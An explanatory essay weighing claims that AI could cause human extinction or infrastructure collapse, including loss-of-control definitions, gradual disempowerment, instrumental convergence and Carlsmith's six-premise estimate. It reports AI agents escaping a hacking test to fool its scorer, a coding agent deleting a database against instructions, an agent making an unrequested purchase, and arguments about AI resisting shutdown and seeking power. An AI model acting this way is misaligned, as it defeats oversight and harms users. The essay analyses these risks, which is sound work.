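# Could AI Cause Human Extinction or the Collapse of Power Grids? The Evidence and Assumptions Behind the Claims

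## The claims and the terms they use

Computer scientists, company leaders and governments have long disputed whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some hold that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or escape human control. Others warn of nearer-term attacks, carried out by AI or with its help, that bring down power grids, water supplies or banks. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces the worry to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people, and to Norbert Wiener, who warned within a decade that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that nobody could stop them. Most scenarios today involve either a self-improving AI that comes to control people or a state or criminal group that uses AI destructively.

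### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) quoted his statement that the technology's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

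*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems. Sceptics have read earlier warnings from the industry as a way to make its products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied any marketing motive, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The timing weakens the suspicion that he was motivated by money, but it doesn't show that his warnings are right. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, so his testimony concerns what colleagues believe and what competition may push them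 to do later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.) He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. However, TechSpot (2026) reported that Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low. He worries about a superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further.

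The warnings about infrastructure came from other people. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI systems escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports Amodei's worry that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to seize the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That passage concerns computers and money, but the Associated Press linked an internet takeover to physical services. Its report, Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), lists electrical grids, water, transport and financial institutions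 as possible targets after such a takeover.

24sata's *Scenarij sudnjeg dana* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named much the same targets to the New York Post. In October Andreas Stuhlmüller, head of the AI research company Elicit, called AI-powered attacks on power, banking, internet or water systems plausible within a year and advised households to prepare for two weeks of disruption. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that he gave no evidence for the timing. The power industry uses milder language. S&P Global's *AI-powered threats put Europe’s power system on high alert* (2026), a discussion with the head of the trade body Eurelectric, describes AI as amplifying both the attacks on utilities and the defences against them.

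The forerunner of these claims is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its text, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta's leaders did not. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the purpose was to "open up discussion". The sentence suited that purpose because it gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. The press release was worded less carefully. Its headline described the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is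 a claim about size, although the signatories had endorsed only a claim about priority.

### Models, agents and misalignment

The claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer first trains such a model on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. This stage is called pretraining and was Coxon's field. Further training then rewards the outputs the developer wants. Engineers therefore shape the model's behaviour indirectly rather than writing it rule by rule. This is why Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in a Washington Times report that people cannot program AI to behave in a certain way.

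Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to take a series of actions without a person approving each step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment that implies nothing about consciousness. It also distinguishes how much freedom people give a system from how reliably the system uses it. For example, an agent with broad permissions may still be poor at long tasks.

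A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, even if it is not hostile. The Hugging Face attack shows how the term applies and why people dispute it. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that OpenAI's agents, while taking a test of hacking skill, broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security around the test. He may well be right, but the case still fits the definition, because training can reward a high score when the developers wanted an honest one. His objection counts against the stronger claim that the agents were pursuing an agenda unrelated to their task.

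### Four harms of different size

Infrastructure collapse is a long, widespread failure of services such as electricity and water that operators cannot quickly restore. Sabotage of connected equipment is a lesser harm. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Food spoiled, and some stores reported fires. The case shows that a remote attack can do physical damage at many sites at once, but Tom's Guide found no confirmed evidence that the attackers used AI. Access to one type of controller also does not give anyone control of a power grid, which is designed and protected differently.

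Sienicki and Sienicki define societal collapse, which they call civilizational collapse, as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain contemporary civilisation. In 2024, one security company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. The disruption exposed how many services depend on a few suppliers, but it provides no evidence that societies would lose the ability to organise repairs.

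An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Permanence is hard to establish. If industrial production collapsed and stayed low for several generations, but survivors kept the knowledge and institutions needed to rebuild, the outcome would be terrible but recoverable. Failure to recover by a certain date does not prove permanence either, without an explanation of why recovery would remain out of reach. An existential catastrophe can also happen without any collapse. In permanent disempowerment, people might remain numerous and prosperous but lose for good any real influence over the direction of civilisation.

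Human extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed billions would not cause extinction if some people survived, and people live far apart, in different conditions, and depend on electricity and trade to very different degrees. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain how the survivors of such a disaster would also die.

Written as probabilities, the gap is easy to see. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and X human extinction. Then

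P(X) = P(C) × P(X given C) + P(X without C)

Sienicki and Sienicki set out a decomposition of this form for existential outcomes in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives the catastrophe a 10% chance and, if it happens, a 5% chance that nobody survives. The first term is then half a percentage point. News of a serious cyberattack may be a good reason to raise the 10%, but it is not by itself a reason to change the 5%. The last term is included because extinction might come without a prior collapse of society, so proving that power grids are robust would not rule it out.

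### Four kinds of claim

Speakers also differ in how much they assert about an outcome. The weakest claim is that the outcome is possible, meaning that at least one coherent route leads to it and nothing known rules that route out. A conditional claim is that the outcome would follow if certain conditions held, which can be true even if those conditions never arise. A probability claim gives a number, which means little unless the speaker specifies both the outcome and the period. Estimates popularly called p(doom) often specify neither. A dated prediction is that the event will happen by a certain time, and it is the only one of these claims that is proved wrong if the date passes without the event.

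The word "could" blurs these differences, above all when a date follows it. Sorted by kind, the public statements look like this:

| Statement | Kind of claim | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement: reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Recommendation that rests on a possibility | Probability, date, mechanism |
| Coxon: developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of a belief in a possibility, with a time limit | Probability; whether the belief is correct |
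| Coxon: AI systems will soon be superhuman and able to hack anything | Loosely dated prediction about capability | What the systems would then do |
| Coxon: companies under pressure to race have to cut corners | Conditional | How much harm the cut corners would cause |
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years | Probability of a stated outcome in a stated period | The route to the outcome |
| Amodei: a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet in 6–12 months | Possibility with a near date, given accelerating progress | Probability; effects on physical services |
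| Russell: AI systems could attack power grids, transport and markets | Possibility | Probability, date, chance of success |
| Stuhlmüller: attacks on power, banking, internet or water are plausible within a year | Possibility with a near date | Probability, scale, duration |

Nobody in the table predicts that AI will kill everyone by a given date. Coxon's remark about superhuman systems comes closest to a dated prediction, but it is about what AI will be able to do. His statement about developers is true if they believe AI is that dangerous, and Hubinger and Marks have said publicly that they do. The statement would be true even if they were wrong about the danger.

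Hubinger's figure is the most definite of the group but also obscures the most. Because he locates the danger in a future superintelligence, his figure combines the chance that one arrives within ten years with the chance that it then kills everyone. Someone who puts these chances at 50% and 20% arrives at 10%, as does someone who reverses them, though the two disagree about both chances. The first person should change her mind if alignment research succeeds, and the second should if progress in AI stalls.

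Critics can challenge a conditional claim by disputing its premise. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepts in Business Standard that matters could get out of hand if AI models copied themselves from place to place faster than people could shut them down, but he says this isn't realistic now because capable models need massive data centres to run. His objection would no longer hold if capable models could run without them.

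Claims about what is possible are still useful, because a possibility can justify a precaution. Down To Earth distinguishes anticipation, which considers what could happen, from prediction, and gives the example of a homeowner who buys flood insurance without forecasting a flood. How much a precaution is worth spending on depends on the probability and size of the loss.

### Three questions about risk, and the evidence for answering them

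Formal risk analysis has a standard way to make such claims comparable. In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick defined risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. By this standard the statements of 2026 are incomplete. Hubinger gives a likelihood and a consequence but only sketches the scenario. Amodei gives part of a scenario and a consequence but no likelihood, and Russell names targets.

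A usable answer to the first question is a threat model, an explicit account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and with what result. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a chain of steps for existential disasters, in which a hazardous process involving AI has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails too. Each link needs its own support. Blocking an essential link reduces the risk from that pathway, though other pathways may remain.

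The available support is of six kinds, which can establish different things. An argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Experiments show what a system does under chosen conditions, which may differ from ordinary use. Incidents are real events, but they are few and people disagree about their causes. For example, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, considers the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

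In the 2023 press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, uses historical analogy, comparing the present with the years before the atomic bomb and with public indifference to pandemics before COVID-19. The comparisons help to show that societies can overlook a danger until late, but they do not establish that AI is such a danger. Other claims rely on expert judgement where data are missing, and Hubinger's 10% is an example. Expert judgement is nearly the only basis for estimating the probability of extinction, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

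Quantitative models can do better where the parts of a system are known and measurable, as with the flow of electricity through a damaged grid. But a formula alone is not a quantitative model. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), but say that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the expression is conceptual shorthand.

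## What loss of control means, and its degrees

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, even if it harms no one. A program that copied itself across the internet and then sat idle would be nearly harmless, though nobody could recall it. An AI system can also do great harm while following instructions, for example by helping a criminal shut down a hospital. Claims that loss of control would lead to infrastructure collapse or extinction therefore need separate evidence, beyond evidence that control could be lost.

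Older industries that deal with dangerous machinery do not supply a ready definition of "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the car industry uses the phrase for a vehicle that swerves off its driver's intended path. In the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. For AI, the paper uses two definitions as reference points, chosen because each came out of long consultation among technical and policy experts.

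### Two definitions and a deleted database

The European Union's AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how they can comply, and the European Commission says this part of its code concerns only a small number of companies. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". Large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure come under a separate heading, cyber offence, so a hacker who brought down a grid using an AI that followed instructions would not have caused a loss of control in this sense.

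The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its 2025 edition described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording is clearer because it depends on what recovery would take, whereas the old wording depended partly on what people knew at the time. In the first hours of an emergency, for example, people may see no clear path to regaining control even if doing so later proves quick and easy.

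A 2025 incident shows how much the two definitions differ. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, deleted an entire production database (a service's live records) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Its user could not reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues accept that the deletion meets the European definition, read literally. It does not meet either version of the international definition, because people could easily regain control of the agent.

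But they doubt that the drafters of the Code of Practice intended the literal reading. A systemic risk must by definition have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the loss of one database meets neither condition. The wording is also ambiguous. Losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model could mean losing any one of these abilities or all of them, and the people in the database case could still shut the agent down.

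Losing records is also different from losing control. Without a backup, the data would have been permanently lost, but the agent would have been no harder to switch off. People could also permanently lose control of an agent well before any damage appeared.

Because definitions differ, two people can disagree about whether an event was a loss of control, and each can be right by their own definition. They could disagree in this way about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would broaden the term further, listing seven alternative criteria that include acting contrary to instructions and operating beyond the intended scope. Some researchers, however, use the term only in connection with superintelligence.

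Bengio and colleagues say that severe loss of control depends on three factors. The system needs the capability to undermine control, for example by evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. It also needs a propensity to use that capability, which may come from its training or from someone's instructions. Finally, people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, access to important systems, such as an energy grid, a financial system or a cloud computing platform. A test in which a model deceives its examiners provides evidence about capability and perhaps propensity, but not about deployment. Some experts consider extinction a plausible result, while others expect that the capabilities will never develop or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

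### Deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control

Because the two definitions cover such different ranges, Stix and colleagues proposed grading events instead. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. Examples are the deleted database and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without asking, when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Deviations do not count as loss of control proper. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control covers maximal and permanent harm, above all human extinction.

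The grades came from a literature review of 130 works. The team kept passages that gave a causal explanation of an outcome, either as a story or as a detailed argument. Forty of these scenarios met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. Two more involved engineered pandemics, and the other four involved a war, a cyber theft, an economic slump and mass psychological harm. All eight that did not end in extinction fell into the bounded category.

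Of the 40 scenarios, 28 were too vague to cost, which shows how imprecise much of the literature is. The mix of outcomes among the other 12 is a less reliable guide to what loss of control would look like. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually simple to calculate. Two of the four entries classed as extinction come from the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith, who were both writing about permanent disempowerment. Dung considers extinction its most likely form, while Carlsmith calls extinction only "one salient route". A story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell also passed the filter. It describes an email assistant that makes its users anxious and distrustful over several years, but nothing in the passage suggests that its makers could not switch it off.

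None of the 12 scenarios costs less than $1.4 billion, and the team infers from this that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller events. But people who write about catastrophic risk choose large disasters as their examples, so the pattern reflects their interests and cannot settle how small an event the term should cover.

### One cost estimate on two axes

The team plotted the 12 scenarios by severity, which means how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, which means how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it has begun. They compare persistence to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not require standing the fallen ones up again. Both axes run from 0 to 100, and a loss of D dollars scores

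score = 100 × log10(D) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the chosen maximum, scores 100. The denominator is the base-10 logarithm of that maximum, about 14.74. For $1.4 billion, the lower boundary of bounded loss of control, the logarithm is 9.146, and 100 × 9.146 / 14.74 gives a score of about 62. For $100 billion, the logarithm is 11 and the score is about 75. Every tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points.

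The boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. They treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, they set the threshold at $100 million, which would score 54. The line between deviation and loss of control therefore depends on which of these thresholds is used. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact.

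Their cost estimates appear below, with the scores that follow from the formula.

| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through hacked financial systems | $3 billion | 64 | The scenario's own phrase, "billions of dollars" |
| Anxiety spread by an email assistant | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | US medical costs if anxiety disorders rose by one percentage point |
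| Blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Published estimates of lost output in a conflict over Taiwan |
| Paralysis of US hospitals, ports and other infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Published estimates for COVID-19 |
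| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | 90 | The first three years of the Great Depression |
| Pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people | $120 trillion | 96 | $50,000 per life |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Average of total world wealth and an estimate at $50,000 per life |

The logarithmic scale compresses differences between the worst outcomes, so a pandemic with more than five billion survivors scores about four points below the death of everyone. It also makes rough estimates look precise. For the paralysis of infrastructure, the estimates based on the two hurricanes are $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, a twentyfold difference that changes the score by less than nine points. The dollar value assigned to extinction is also a convention. At $50,000 per life, today's eight billion people come to $400 trillion, but the team took an estimate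 of $600 trillion from the American judge Richard Posner, which implies 12 billion lives at the same rate.

A more basic limitation is that both axes show the same measurement. Published scenarios seldom describe persistence in any detail, so the team used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal. The graph cannot provide evidence that severe events are also hard to stop, because the method assumes it. Stix and colleagues disclose this and recommend research on cases where severity and persistence differ. For example, a market crash might destroy trillions of dollars and be over within a day, while an AI that nobody could remove from a small agency's computers might persist for years at little cost. The formula would still give the crash the higher persistence score.

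### The argument from a state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably face loss of control eventually. As AI systems improve, companies and governments have more reason to use them for important work and to give them more tools and authority. Restrictions become a disadvantage, especially when competitors drop theirs. Society then reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which some advanced system has, or could acquire, all the resources, permissions and capabilities it would need to cause a loss of control. The team compares this state to a bomb that lacks only something to ignite it.

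The catalyst for loss of control is a malfunction. It may be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error unrelated to the system's aims. The paper gives the example of older GPT models, which explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain rare string of characters. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction during its working life. Even a complete solution to alignment would therefore leave some chance of a catalyst, and once society is vulnerable, every deployment carries that risk.

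The step from competition to wider permissions has the best support, and Bengio and colleagues describe the same economic and strategic pressures. A state of vulnerability requires both wider permissions and capabilities sufficient to cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on which capabilities or what level of them would suffice, so for now nobody could tell whether society had entered that state.

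Loss of control also probably doesn't require a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. A system that obeyed would be working as its user intended. Stix and colleagues mention misuse only in a footnote, as one way malfunctions may arise. If anything, this objection strengthens their conclusion by adding another route to the same outcome.

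The step from malfunction to loss of control is much weaker. Software fails constantly, usually without serious consequences. A model that gives a nonsensical answer to a rare string has malfunctioned, but that doesn't make it resist being switched off. Conditions would have to be extremely fragile for just any error to cause a loss of control. If the state of vulnerability is defined that strictly, growing permissions are weak evidence that society will reach it. Society may well reach a more loosely defined state of vulnerability, but most malfunctions still won't cause a loss of control there.

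The comparison with dice can be put into numbers. If each deployment independently carries a probability p of loss of control, the chance of at least one case in n deployments is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure, the total chance is about 10% after 1,000 deployments and over 99.9% after 100,000. The total approaches certainty this way only if the risk per deployment stays roughly constant. If the yearly chance started at 1% and safety work halved it every year, the total would stay below 2% no matter how many years passed.

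Stix and colleagues give no value for p and say they do not estimate how likely any scenario is. Phrases such as "highly improbable", which they use for a vulnerable world staying safe, are therefore judgements, not calculated probabilities. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which guides action under uncertainty but does not make an event more likely.

Their own remedy weakens the conclusion further. They call a loss of control "suspended" while safeguards hold it off, and they recommend keeping it suspended permanently. They think this may be feasible in theory, and if it is, loss of control need never happen. If it does happen, their argument covers any outcome from a $1.4 billion accident upwards and gives no particular reason to expect extinction.

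### Gradual disempowerment

The scenarios so far mostly involve a system that people want to stop but cannot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI seizes power. It argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems until the result was an existential catastrophe. This would not require a hostile AI or any one breakthrough, because current trends and incentives could be enough.

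A state funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems did most of the work and taxes on the companies that ran them funded the state, that reason would weaken, even if every official meant well. Each decision to replace a person with a cheaper AI system would make sense to whoever made it, and each system might do exactly what its owner asked.

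*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version of disempowerment as a chain of events. Capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Since no single AI causes this, much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. The paper also uses "gradual loss of control" for a different process, in which many small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, whereas disempowerment needs no such event.

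Disempowerment counts as loss of control under some definitions but not others. The European wording fits it badly, because every individual model might remain easy to direct, modify and shut down. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control and treat it separately from the active kind. Stix and colleagues leave it out because of its uncertain nature. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from safety engineering and includes it at the slow end of a range that begins with an AI rapidly copying itself out of its developer's computers. A score in dollars would be little use here, since an economy run by AI might grow quickly while people lost their say in it.

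*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critically examines two of these scenarios, finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. They depend heavily on that assumption because disempowerment would require AI that can replace people almost everywhere. People keep some bargaining power as long as important work requires them. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, but equally plausible that it will continue or accelerate.

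Employment figures do not yet show a change on the necessary scale. A February 2026 survey by Bengio and colleagues cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and total employment, although other studies found fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Past automation displaced many workers and later brought new jobs and higher wages. Economists who expect a different outcome this time are thinking of AI that outperforms people at nearly every task.

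Even very large job losses would not by themselves mean that humans had lost control of AI. They would leave people destitute only if governments failed to share the proceeds from AI, and people without jobs could still vote. If a few owners kept control of the AI systems, most people would lose power to those owners. That could become a lasting tyranny, but humans would still be directing the systems.

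Defenders of the thesis can reply that the process would erode votes and redistribution too. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major intervention in society. Slow change gives people time to respond if they recognise it. But Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment when control was lost. That would make the process hard to stop, and it also makes the thesis hard to test. To show that the result would be an existential catastrophe, defenders must also explain why later generations could never regain their influence.

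## The argument that a capable AI would seek power

An AI might resist shutdown, gather resources and outmanoeuvre people because doing so would help it finish its task. Nobody would have to program it to seek power, because almost any goal could give it a reason to. This account of losing control is more widely discussed than gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI trying to take control.

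### Means that suit many ends

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 article and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives Bostrom's list of five such means, which follows Omohundro's. An agent that stays in operation can keep working towards its goal, and if nobody alters the goal, the agent's future actions will still serve it. Greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources also tend to help.

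A machine whose only task is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot calculate them while it is off. The argument therefore does not depend on the machine having a survival instinct or ambition.

Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked ramps away so the seekers could not use them. Training can therefore produce resource-gathering that nobody directly rewarded. However, control of the blocks determined which team won, and the trainers made no attempt to discourage the behaviour. Locking up ramps is also very different from seeking control over people.

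That gap is central to the philosopher David Thorstad's critique in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In his definition, Bostrom starts from the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

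An agent might also pursue some power and then stop. Most people want an income, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. A prediction of catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish that claim.

Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from power-seeking with the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. The system is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it is not trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking resources if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, and resisting control if it tried to prevent its removal from the grid. Even then, it would be far from seeking control over humanity.

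### Indifference and the resources people need

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the thesis furthest. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, even if it hated no one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers reward behaviour, a system could form any aims that produce that behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food and left people with a taste for sweetness that calorie-free sweeteners can satisfy. They expect a superintelligence's aims to be just as hard to foresee, and think few such aims would be best served by a world full of healthy people. In their account, the system would use matter and energy for its own purposes, including what people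 need to live, and people would die as a side effect, like insects on a building site. It might also remove people deliberately because they could build a rival.

The least controversial part of the argument is that malice is unnecessary. Sienicki and Sienicki agree, though they add that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Carlsmith also thinks that an AI that didn't hate people might still find it useful to harm those who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources.

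For an AI's pursuit of power to cause human extinction, its aims would also have to give almost no weight to people, and it would have to seek the resources they depend on and be able to take them against resistance. An AI with a modest goal might need only one data centre. A defender of the argument can reply that a system with many aims needs only one that is open-ended, and that extra resources can make even a modest goal slightly more certain to be achieved. But that slight gain is a weak motive for a fight the system might lose. It becomes a strong motive only if the system is already so powerful that it would risk almost nothing by fighting, so the argument about aims depends heavily on an assumption about capability.

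A common analogy with evolution compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers control much of how they build an AI. He still takes the underlying worry seriously, and in a note on a later, condensed edition, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he writes that people are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species" without knowing whether they can control it.

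### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote the report while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He has since joined Anthropic, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*. He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

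Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column gives figures from a group of forecasters who assessed the same premises in 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Forecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
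| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise reflects a distinction between two standards of safety. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any physically possible conditions. He is much less sure how hard it is to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, since developers can test it, monitor it and limit what it can do. At the fourth premise he allows for smaller failures that would serve as warnings. At the fifth he notes that $1 trillion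 is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the disempowerment of everyone.

The 5% is a probability of disempowerment, not of extinction, which Carlsmith treats as only one route to disempowerment. He says an AI could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the third and fifth premises rise from 40% to 80%, the product becomes about 21%. If both fall to 10%, it becomes about 0.3%. Someone who thinks recent progress in AI has settled the first two premises can set them to 100%, but if the other four figures stay the same, this raises the product only to 9.9%, less than double Carlsmith's estimate. The remaining uncertainty is about what the systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

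When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he announced that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises in his note.

### The dispute over multiplying

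The rule for combining the probabilities is sound. Critics object to how people estimate them, and Carlsmith discusses several of these concerns himself.

One problem is that people judge later premises without imagining the earlier ones as true. The fifth premise applies only if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, which means developers have missed or ignored the warnings. Further failure is more likely in that world than in today's, so people who judge the fifth premise from today's standpoint will set its probability too low.

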